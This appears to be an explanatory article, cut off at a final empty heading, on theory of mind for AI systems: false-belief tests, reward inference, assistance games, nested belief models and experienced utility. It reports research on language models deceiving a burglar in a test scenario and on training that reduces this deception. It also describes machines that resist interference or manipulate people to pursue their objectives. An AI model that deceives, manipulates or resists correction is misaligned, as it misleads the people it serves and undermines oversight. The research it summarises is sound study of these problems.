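# Theory of Mind for AI Systems: Modelling What Another Agent Experiences and Wants, and Why Values Are Hard to Infer from Behaviour

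## What it takes to model another mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists began to study it under that name in the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then in children. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the subject because a system that serves people also has to infer what they believe and want, mostly from what they do. This is hard mainly because many combinations of beliefs, wants and ways of deciding lead to the same behaviour.

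### From chimpanzees to the false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour.

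Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the bars, or lay beyond a box that blocked his arm. In the hardest problem, heavy cement blocks weighed the box down. A trainer froze each tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid influencing her. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block problem. In later problems that didn't involve food, she matched a key to an actor locked in a cage, and a burning wick to an actor shivering beside a heater that wasn't working.

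Sarah could not have succeeded by matching objects in the photographs to objects on the tapes, since every object appeared in every banana scene. Premack and Woodruff took more seriously the possibility that she was completing familiar sequences from memory, which they conceded the first experiment could not rule out. They interpreted her choices as a sign that she attributed a purpose to the man (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They also considered an explanation they called empathy, in which Sarah imagined herself in the cage and picked what she would do there. To test it, they filmed the banana problems again with a second actor, Bill, for whom Sarah had never shown any affection. Keith, the man in the original tapes, was her favourite trainer. For each tape she could choose a good outcome or a bad one, usually a mishap such as falling over the box.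 She chose the good outcome for Keith eight times out of eight, and for Bill twice out of eight. If she had only been working out what she would do in the cage, the identity of the actor would have made no difference.

The Keith and Bill result was also hard for the experimenters to interpret. When Sarah picked the photograph of Bill on the floor, she might have been predicting what would happen to him or choosing what she would like to happen to him. Premack and Woodruff thought the second more likely, but their only evidence was her choices, which were consistent with both.

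None of these tests required Sarah to recognise that someone else was wrong about the world. This is a serious gap, because when an actor's beliefs are true, an observer can predict the actor's behaviour from the facts alone. An observer who knows where the bananas are can predict where the man will reach without considering what he believes. The facts and the actor's beliefs lead to different predictions only when the beliefs are false.

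The false-belief test exploits this. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original in 1983, with a puppet called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another while he is away. The version most people know is the Sally–Anne test of Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, who simplified the story so that autistic children could follow it. It goes like this:

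1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room.
2. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket. To give it, the child has to keep their own belief about where the marble is (in the box) separate from Sally's (in the basket), and use Sally's belief to predict where she will look. Control questions check that the child remembers where the marble was and knows where it is now, so that a wrong answer is not simply due to losing track of the story.

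No child between three and four passed Wimmer and Perner's false-belief test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997). Most children in the Western populations that psychologists usually study begin to pass between three and five. But two-year-olds already understand that different people have different goals and desires. Research on chimpanzees shows a similar pattern. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work after Premack and Woodruff and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

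A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Bloom and German (2000) pointed out that a child who understands that beliefs can be false may still fail, because the child must follow two characters, remember both locations and realise that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Researchers can check for this with an equally difficult task that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes Debbie Zaitchik's 1990 version, in which Sally photographs the ball before Anne moves it, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. A child who passes the photograph task but fails the original one has trouble with beliefs in particular. Later experiments also complicated the account of when children begin to understand false beliefs. In versions without language, which record where infants look,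 children of 25, 15 and even 13 months behaved as if they expected people to act on false beliefs. Psychologists still disagree about whether infants have the full concept but lack the memory and language to show it, or have a simpler system that the adult one later supplements.

### Theorising and simulating

Theory-theory, the first of two classic accounts of how people model other minds, holds that people tacitly know everyday generalisations about minds and apply them to the case at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example that if someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to take that action. Anyone who knows that a neighbour wants a newspaper, and that she believes the corner shop sells them, can infer where she is going. Some theorists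 hold that children learn such generalisations much as scientists do, by testing hypotheses against evidence, while others hold that the core of the theory is innate.

Simulation theory does without most of this knowledge. A chess player who wants to anticipate her opponent imagines having the opponent's position and aims, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and expects the opponent to choose the same one. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two methods to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics or build a model of the plane and test it. Simulation is like the second method, with the predictor's own mind as the model.

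The methods go wrong in different ways. A theory can contain a false generalisation, or miss an exception that common sense would catch. Simulation tends towards egocentric error, because the simulator starts from her own beliefs and tastes and has to suppress them wherever they differ from the other person's. A voter who thinks one candidate is the obvious choice will predict that her acquaintance will vote the same way, until she remembers things the acquaintance has said and tries to imagine voting as a different sort of person.

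Daniel Dennett argued that simulation is really theory in disguise. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge and imagines what will happen when the wind blows relies entirely on what they know of physics, and Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that people, unlike bridges, are similar enough to one another that one person's mental machinery can stand in for another's without any theory of how it works. The reply seems right, but it restricts simulation to cases where modeller and target are alike. Heal also accepted that predicting a drug's effect on someone's mood requires information about the drug. Many theorists now combine simulation and theory. The need for likeness matters for AI systems because they may not make decisions the way people do. Unless its designers can supply that likeness,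 an AI system needs something closer to a theory of how beliefs and wants produce action.

Such a model also needs a way to work out what the person believes. Gurney and Marsella (2026) argue in *The Theory of Mind Utility* that existing formal accounts mostly take beliefs as given, when the main task is to reconstruct what the person has seen and heard, in what order and from whom. They use the example of an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has only read the label, believes the bag holds chocolate. But she would believe it held popcorn if a friend she trusts had already told her to expect popcorn and ignore the label.

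### Utility, reward and policy

Both accounts describe how mental states lead to action. An observer has to work backwards from actions to mental states, which is why cognitive scientists call mind-reading an inverse problem. Before a machine can infer mental states this way, it needs an explicit model of how they produce action, and AI researchers borrow from economics and operations research to build one.

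The basic device is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is anything that perceives and acts. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. If an action leads to an outcome with utility 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to one with utility 0, its expected utility is 3, so a rational agent would prefer a guaranteed outcome with utility 4. The numbers represent only preferences, so they measure how good an outcome feels only if the agent always prefers what feels best.

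Most choices have consequences for later choices, and for these the standard tool is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it underlies two separate traditions of inferring preferences from behaviour, one in econometrics and one in machine learning. An MDP has five ingredients:

- **States**, the situations the agent can be in.
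- **Actions**, the options open to the agent in each state.
- **Transition probabilities**, written p(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.
- **A reward function**, r(s, a), which gives each step a number. The agent's wants are read off from it.
- **A discount factor**, γ, between 0 and 1, the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward relative to this step's. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

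A policy is the rule, possibly random, that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. To compare single actions one needs the value of each, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [average of V(s′), weighted by p(s′ | s, a)]

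Here V(s′) is the highest expected total the agent can still achieve from state s′. Eating a pastry that tastes good now but spoils the afternoon has a high r and perhaps a low Q.

A perfect maximiser takes the action with the highest Q every time, and so, ties aside, always does the same thing in the same state. People do not. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that they are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value):

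P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ [sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′]

The number β is the rationality coefficient. (Economists, including Rawat and Rust, often use the same letter for the discount factor.) Suppose there are two actions and one is worth 1 more than the other. At β = 0 the agent ignores the difference and picks each half the time. At β = 1 it picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 3 about 95 per cent. As β grows without limit, the agent approaches a perfect maximiser. Widening the gap has the same effect as raising β, so a Boltzmann-rational agent is less likely to make a mistake when it would lose more value by doing so.

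The randomness in the formula does not have to represent error. Rawat and Rust describe how econometricians derive the same probabilities for a person who never errs. Each day the person takes the best option, but which option is best depends on circumstances that the observer cannot see. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the choices look Boltzmann-rational from outside. Machine-learning researchers derive the formula differently, by adding a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. A good fit to the formula therefore does not show whether a person made mistakes or had reasons that nobody recorded.

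A planner is whatever turns an agent's reward function into its policy, including all the agent's biases and errors. Perfect maximisation, Boltzmann-rational choice at a given β, and the habit of repeating whatever one did yesterday are all planners. An agent can only plan with the transition probabilities it believes in, so a misinformed person with a sound planner and a sensible reward function can still behave oddly.

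### Mira at the fork

Mira, an invented person, passes a fork in the road each day at lunchtime. One branch leads to a bakery and the other to a salad bar. Over ten days she goes to the bakery eight times and to the salad bar twice.

This is a small MDP with three states (the fork, the bakery and the salad bar), and she has two actions at the fork. An observer can write all of that down, along with her ten choices, but can't see what produced those choices.

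| Unknown | Place in the formal picture | Some possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes is on sale | The transition probabilities she plans with | She knows both menus; she thinks the salad bar runs out by noon; nobody has told her that the bakery now sells salads too |
| What she wants | The reward function | Fresh bread; a short queue; a chat with the baker; a better diet |
| What she enjoys | Outside the MDP, unless her wants follow her enjoyment | She likes the salads more than she expects to; the pastry is a pleasure for five minutes |
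| How she decides | The planner | She weighs up the two lunches each day; she follows the smell of bread; she goes where she went yesterday |

Different combinations of these unknowns can explain the same choice. On the two days Mira had salad, she may have seen a notice that the bakery was shut, wanted a change, or taken a wrong turn while on the phone. The third row is the easiest to overlook, because everyday speech hardly separates wanting a thing from enjoying it. An outcome's experienced utility is how good or bad it feels to the person, as opposed to how strongly she chooses it, and a record of choices doesn't measure it directly.

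### Russell's proposal

Suppose a software assistant has to order Mira's lunch. An engineer could give it a fixed objective, such as ordering whatever she has bought most often. That would serve her well only if the frequency of her purchases measured what she wants, and the table lists several reasons it might not.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made this the centre of a general argument about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls the usual approach the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works in chess, but people can seldom state their real-world objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine will pursue the flawed version anyway, acquiring resources and resisting interference if necessary. Russell's example is social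 media software that selects content to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by changing users so that their clicking becomes easier to predict.

In place of the standard model Russell proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

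The second principle makes a difference only if the machine may learn more about which of several utility functions is right. Russell grants that if nothing could ever resolve the uncertainty, the machine could maximise the average of the functions, which would return it to the standard model. When more evidence may arrive, this averaging is a mistake because it can be better to ask, wait or do something easily undone. For example, an assistant that may still learn why Mira goes to the bakery should not commit her to a year-long pastry subscription.

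Russell and colleagues made the idea precise as the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment to maximise the human's reward function, which in the basic version only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises these as it watches the human act. Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from observed behaviour, but it assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the human may act differently because the robot is there, for instance to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should conclude from an action therefore depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. If Mira walks to the salad bar to show the assistant that she likes salad, the walk is stronger evidence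 of her preference than the same walk on an ordinary day.

Under suitable assumptions, a robot in this position never loses by letting the human switch it off, since her reaching for the switch is evidence about what she wants. This is the proposal's main attraction for people who worry about control, and it does not depend on the robot ever learning exactly what she wants. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported on Russell's October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In it, he called machines that know exactly what people want an unattainable goal and regretted having introduced the word "alignment" for the problem. His remark about unattainable knowledge fits the second principle, which requires a machine to act well while it remains unsure.

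*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but it assumes that they have one. It also treats facts about how people behave as if they settled how a machine ought to act. Russell concedes part of this in his list of open problems, which includes people whose preferences change over time, and extensions of the game already cover people who do not know their own preferences or who choose imperfectly. But each extension needs a more complicated account of how a person's wants lead to actions, and the robot can learn from Mira's ten lunches only through such an account.

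## Keeping each agent's beliefs and wants separate

Suppose the bakery has begun to sell salads. The assistant that orders Mira's lunch has read this on the bakery's website, but nobody has told Mira, and she walks to the salad bar. If the assistant stores the new menu as a fact that everyone knows, it will conclude that she prefers the salad bar to the bakery. But she may want a salad and know of only one place that sells them. To allow for this, the assistant needs an indexed model, a record that labels each belief, want or experience with the agent who has it and keeps it separate from the assistant's own. A designer can build one by representing the other agent's mind explicitly, or by reusing the mechanisms that produce the system's own beliefs and wants.

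### Labels in epistemic logic

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, the formula for a belief includes the name of the agent who holds it. For example, B_Sally(basket) means that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander works through the Sally–Anne test in dynamic epistemic logic, which also describes how events change beliefs.

The operator B rests on the idea of possible worlds, which are the different ways things might be. Sally believes something if it is true in every world she considers possible. The story then runs as follows:

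1. Before Sally leaves, both women consider only one world possible, the one with the marble in the basket.
2. While she is away, one of two events could take place: either the marble moves to the box, or nothing happens. The marble does move. Anne considers only that event possible, and Sally considers only the other.
3. Combining the starting world with each event gives two worlds. The marble is in the box in the real one and in the basket in the other. Anne considers only the real world possible, and Sally only the other.

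The final state is therefore: box, and B_Anne(box), and B_Sally(basket). A child who passes the test is in this state of mind:

B_child(not basket) and B_child(B_Sally(basket))

The child believes that the marble isn't in the basket and that Sally believes it is. These beliefs are consistent only because the second is about what Sally believes. Bolander shows that two tempting rules would each produce a contradiction. Under the first, the child adopts whatever she thinks Sally believes, so she ends up believing both that the marble is in the basket and that it isn't. Under the second, she assumes Sally shares her own beliefs, so she attributes both beliefs to Sally. The first rule is harmless for knowledge, because whatever someone knows is true. But an agent that follows either rule for beliefs can't attribute a belief it considers false to anyone else without contradiction. A system that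 keeps everyone's beliefs in one unlabelled list in effect follows both rules.

An agent with no theory of mind could pass by accident if it missed the move and reported its own belief, but it would then fail the control question about where the marble is now. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that uses this logic to reason about what people believe and what they believe about one another.

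Bolander's language has no operator for wants, but it is easy to add one, W, to see what labels do for them. Suppose the baker has decided that Mira loves his pastries:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W_Mira(salad) | Mira wants a salad |
| B_baker(W_Mira(pastry)) | The baker believes that Mira wants a pastry |
| B_Mira(B_baker(W_Mira(pastry))) | Mira believes that the baker believes she wants a pastry |

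All three can be true together. If the baker keeps a pastry back for her, his behaviour is evidence of what he believes about her, and only indirectly of what she wants. If she buys it to avoid disappointing him, an observer who leaves out the third row will mistake her politeness for a taste for pastry. The order of the operators matters as much as the names. "The baker believes that Mira wants a pastry" can be true when "Mira wants a pastry" is false.

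This kind of logic has two limits as a model of people. Its agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real person does. It also treats belief as all or nothing, whereas an assistant that has watched ten lunches should hold its beliefs about what Mira wants with varying degrees of confidence.

### Probabilities over other people's models

Decision theorists represent degrees of belief with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly, so it keeps a probability for each state and revises it after every observation. In a standard example, a player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. Listening has a payoff of −1, and the player hears the growl from the wrong side 15 per cent of the time. A player with one move left should open a door only when more than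 90 per cent sure that it hides the prize, because at 90 per cent opening is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. One growl makes the player 85 per cent sure, and a second from the same side raises this to 97 per cent.

An ordinary POMDP can represent a second player only as noise. For example, each door might open by itself one turn in ten, with the tiger moving behind either door at random whenever one opens. Two matching growls would then make the first player only 95 per cent sure where the tiger is. Because the noise is fixed in advance, the first player can never learn the second player's habits.

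Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, solve this with the interactive POMDP, in which an agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a physical state and a model of the other agent. Some models are crude, such as one in which the other agent takes every action equally often. The more useful ones, which they call intentional, give the other agent beliefs, available actions, ways of observing the world and a reward function, and assume that it acts rationally on them. Because each intentional model includes a reward function, the probabilities assigned to these models can express how strongly A believes that B wants x. The assistant might assign 0.7 to the possibility that Mira wants salad and has never heard of the bakery's new menu, and 0.3 to the possibility that she knows both menus and prefers the salad bar. Gmytrasiewicz and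 Doshi find that agents who plan this way do at least as well as agents who treat others as noise, and usually better.

Modelling another agent is difficult because that agent may be modelling the first one too. Mira may have beliefs about the assistant, including beliefs about what it believes about her, and so on without end. No computer can solve this endless nesting exactly, so researchers limit the number of levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the usual definition of these levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and each further level adds models from the level below.

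Modelling even a few levels of beliefs about beliefs takes a lot of computation. If every probability is rounded to the nearest tenth, a level-0 belief about a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the bakery is open, can take 11 values. A level-1 agent needs a probability for each combination of the fact and the other agent's belief, which makes 2 × 11 = 22 combinations. There are 44,352,165 ways to spread ten tenths over those, so a level-2 agent needs probabilities for twice that many combinations, or about 89 million, even with every agent's wants held fixed.

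Planning adds to the computation because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with how far ahead an agent looks. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (Hoang and Low, 2013) points out that nesting worsens both this problem and the growth in combinations. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) identifies the underlying loop, in which inferring what another agent has in mind requires working out what it would plan, and its planning involves inference of its own.

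Hoang and Low's remedy is to predict the other agent as if it could see everything and assumed that everyone else could too. The computation required then grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning and the number of steps ahead. They also prove that the shortcut introduces little error for an agent that doesn't model anyone else and can observe the world accurately. The assumption may be reasonable for cars at a junction, but an agent that sees everything has no false beliefs, so a Sally modelled this way would look for her marble in the box.

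### A graph of what someone has seen and heard

Gurney and Marsella's Theory of Mind Utility focuses on how a person came to believe what she does, which this shortcut leaves out. It represents her situation as a graph whose nodes stand for agents and states of affairs, including states that aren't real, such as a popcorn bag full of chocolate. The edges between nodes have types, including belief, trust, intention and desire, so the graph can represent wants, which dynamic epistemic logic doesn't. Each edge also has two numbers, one for how clearly the observer can make out the relationship and one for how reliable it has proved in earlier inferences. Each agent's node holds an ordered list of what that agent has been exposed to.

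The graph distinguishes having a false belief from having no belief, which are easy to confuse. A person has a false belief when a belief edge connects her to a state that isn't real, and no belief when there is no edge. If Mira has never wondered whether the bakery sells salads, the assistant only needs to tell her that it does. If she is sure it doesn't, perhaps because the baker once told her so, the assistant has to give her a reason to change her mind.

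To infer a belief, the procedure generates candidate graphs one at a time and scores from 0 to 1 how well each accounts for the person's behaviour, given what she has been exposed to. It stops when its confidence is high enough or when it has used up a fixed number of attempts, and it returns the best candidate. One formula that Gurney and Marsella offer for confidence is

C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

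where f₁ to fₙ are the scores so far. If three rival explanations of Mira's walk each score 0.6, confidence reaches 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, although nothing favours one explanation over the others. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge this. C measures whether the behaviour makes sense at all, and a user who read it as the probability that the returned explanation is right would be badly misled.

The proposal caps the depth of nesting at the observer's own capacity for such reasoning, or at the capacity the observer attributes to the other person if that is lower. When no candidate fits well enough, the relationships responsible lose credibility in later inferences and never fully regain it.

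The claim that earlier formal accounts take beliefs as given doesn't fit interactive POMDPs well, because their model of another agent can include the agent's past observations and how the world produces them. The Utility adds an explicit treatment of trust in sources, missing beliefs and failed explanations. Gurney and Marsella's code shows that their definitions are consistent with one another. They deliberately leave open how to generate and score candidates, which is most of the practical difficulty.

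### Reusing one's own machinery

All of these methods model the other agent from the outside. Alternatively, a system can apply its own way of valuing things to another agent, an approach that resembles simulation theory. EMOTE, a method by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, infers another agent's rewards by referring to the learning agent's own values. If the learner is drawn to green balls and the other agent to red ones, EMOTE treats red for the other agent as the counterpart of green for the learner. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) also use an agent's own values, in their case to make it more considerate. Their Empathic DQN, a variant of a standard learning algorithm, estimates how good a situation is for others and adds this to the situation's value for the agent itself. It assumes that some rewards, such as the penalty for physical harm, are much the same for everyone.

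In *Sympathetic Minds*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a machine does not need to model people the way people model one another. People have to simulate each other because a brain is too complicated to work out from scratch. Yudkowsky calls this simulation empathy. Sympathy is a further step, in which one person hurts because another is hurt, and he suggests that it was a short step for evolution because the machinery for simulation already existed. A computer can instead run a separate model of a person, with different algorithms if those work better, and keep the results out of its own motives. For example, a machine that wants only paperclips would predict people's reactions to get more paperclips out of them, much as someone learns which levers to pull on a complicated machine.

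Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, disagrees about how easily a learning system could keep the two separate. By empathy he means feeling and responding to another's emotions as if they were one's own, which is closer to Yudkowsky's sympathy. He argues that a brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model that estimates the reward of new ones from its internal description of them. A good description of the world will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because storing every concept once for oneself and again for others would take about twice the space and data. A reward model that generalises smoothly will then give her pain some of the negative value it has learned to give one's own. Millidge expects the effect to be stronger between similar individuals, and cites evidence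 that rats will not pull a lever for food if it also gives another rat a painful shock. He exempts agents that can look up the true utility of any situation without learning it, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward. He thinks AIXI would understand other minds very well but have no empathy for them.

Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the effect would not last. Someone who likes tofu may expect to like feta because the two look alike, but one bite corrects that expectation if it is wrong. Similarly, someone who watches a friend eat tofu tastes nothing and stays hungry, so the observer's reward model learns that the friend's eating doesn't reward the observer.

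A toy reward model with two weights shows both effects. The first weight applies whenever anyone has a good lunch, and the second applies only when the lunch is the model's own. At first the model learns only from its own lunches, each of which brings a reward of 1. Both weights apply every time, so ordinary training that starts from zero raises each to 0.5, and the model predicts a reward of 0.5 from someone else's lunch. This is the spillover that Millidge describes. But the actual reward from watching someone else eat is 0. Once the model also trains on such cases, the first weight falls to 0 and the second rises to 1, which removes the spillover. The model still represents both events as good lunches, and Byrnes agrees that this overlap in meaning is stable, but it no longer affects motivation.

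Adults do feel for one another, so something must stop the correction in people. Byrnes thinks it is a specific evolved mechanism, and reports that Millidge gave a similar answer when pressed. The rats don't settle this, since both accounts allow for animals with such a mechanism. Byrnes's argument is more convincing for artificial systems, because a designer can't rely on the spillover to survive training unless something in the training keeps rewarding it. None of the three writers doubts that a capable system could understand people without caring about them, and an assistant with a perfect indexed model of Mira would still need a reason to act on her wants.

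### Training a model to treat self and other alike

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, deliberately try to train the overlap into language models to make them less deceptive. Their test scenario puts the model in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds an expensive item and another holds a cheap one, and only the model knows which is which. Both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive item. Bob asks where it is, and the researchers count the model's answer as deceptive if it sends him to the room with the cheap item.

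They wrote pairs of short training prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, "you" want to steal an item and have to suggest a room to yourself, and in the other Bob wants to steal it and the suggestion is for Bob. They ran the model on both prompts, measured the average squared difference between its internal activations at one chosen layer, and trained the model to reduce that difference, without ever rewarding honest answers. They repeated the training five times for each of three models and tested each trained model on 250 scenarios with new rooms and objects.

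| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general test of conversational ability, marked out of ten, hardly changed for Mistral and fell by about 0.4 points for each of the larger models. The researchers also checked whether the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob, using a test in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places and the model has to report where Bob thinks it is. All three models answered every question correctly before training. Afterwards the two smaller ones still did, but CalmeRys fell to 95.2 per cent.

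The results carried over unevenly to new stories. In a treasure-hunt story, deception fell from about 100 per cent to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7 per cent in Mistral. In a story about escaping from a locked room, Mistral still deceived 59 per cent of the time. Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a simple simulated agent whose rewards encouraged it to lure a rival into a trap. Afterwards, the agent moved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

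One critic objected that the result was unsurprising, because the model had merely learned to give Bob the obvious answer it would give itself. Vaiana, a co-author, replied that the training prompts don't say what is in any room, and that the method pushes the two sets of activations towards each other without favouring either. He would have expected the model to end up choosing each room about half the time, yet it consistently moved towards honesty. He conceded that the team had not shown that the method generalises robustly, or compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the overlap contributes. Vaiana agrees that complete overlap would ruin a model's abilities, and hopes for overlap only in narrow areas such as dangerous deception.

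Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future work might increase the overlap between how a system represents its own preferences and how it represents the user's. The symmetry that Vaiana stresses becomes a problem here, because an assistant could increase the overlap either by adopting Mira's preferences or by attributing its own to her, and the training objective would score both equally well. The second is the egocentric error that simulation is prone to and that an indexed model is meant to prevent.

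### What researchers find inside language models

Nobody designs a large language model to keep separate records for separate people, but researchers can look for such records in its activations. This helps because a model may pass a false-belief test by imitating the many similar stories in its training text. Carauleanu and colleagues built on *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), in which Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained simple linear classifiers on a model's activations. The classifiers could read off both what a character in a story believed and what was actually the case. When the researchers altered the activations that carried this information, the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions changed sharply. This second step matters because a classifier can also pick up information that the model never uses.

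Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how one model, Llama 3 70B, connects a belief to its owner. They used short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object. For instance, one fills a bottle with beer and the other fills a cup with coffee, and neither necessarily sees what the other does. By copying activations from one story into another and observing how the answer changed, they identified a sequence of steps:

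1. While processing the story, the model marks each character, object and state with its place in the order of mention, such as "first character" or "second object".
2. It stores the marks of the character and the object together at the word for the state, for example at "beer".
3. When a question asks what a character believes about an object, the model uses those two marks to find the matching state, and then retrieves the word itself. Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback.
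4. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, the model forms a further mark that links the observer to the person observed, and uses it to add what that person did to the observer's beliefs.

The third step works much like the subscript in B_Sally, except that the label is a position in the story instead of a name. The fourth does part of what Gurney and Marsella ask for, because it derives a belief from what the character could see. The stories are very simple, though, with two characters and beliefs only about objects, such as bottles and cups. A belief about what another character wants, like the baker's about Mira, would need one label inside another.

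## Representing what a person experiences

An indexed model of Mira should include how her lunch feels to her, but her choices don't reliably show this. Part of the problem is that "utility" can mean three things: how much an outcome influences her choices, how good or bad it feels to her, or how well it serves everything she cares about, including other people's welfare. An assistant that uses one number for all three will sometimes choose badly for her.

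### Choosing and feeling

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish an outcome's decision utility, which is its weight in decisions, from its experienced utility. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used "utility" in the experienced sense, to mean pleasure and pain. Economists later dropped that meaning because they thought nobody could measure pleasure. They also thought choices would supply all the necessary information, since they expected rational people who wanted pleasure to choose whatever brought the most of it.

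Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten and is as likely to use that toaster as the other. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 participants completed two trials. In one trial, they held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. In interviews, participants showed no sign of wanting to endure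 more pain.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak–end rule, which says that people remember an episode as roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end. Most participants, 21 in all, noticed the water warming, and their average pain rating fell from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90, on a scale up to 14. If 8.5 was the peak, the rule gives a remembered pain of 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 6.45 for the long one. Of the 21, 17 chose the long trial. An episode's duration hardly affects how people remember it. Among patients who had a colonoscopy, an uncomfortable bowel examination, the correlation between its length and how they later rated it was only 0.03.

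As a better measure of a whole episode, Kahneman and colleagues propose its total utility:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, and v is a function that never decreases, with v(0) = 0. Kahneman and colleagues derive this measure from three conditions: adding a neutral stretch of time changes nothing, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing part of an episode with a better part improves the whole. By this measure the long trial is worse, so anyone who inferred pain from the participants' choices would rank the trials in the wrong order. Kahneman and colleagues apply the measure only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard, and they don't claim that experience is all that matters.

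### Wanting and liking

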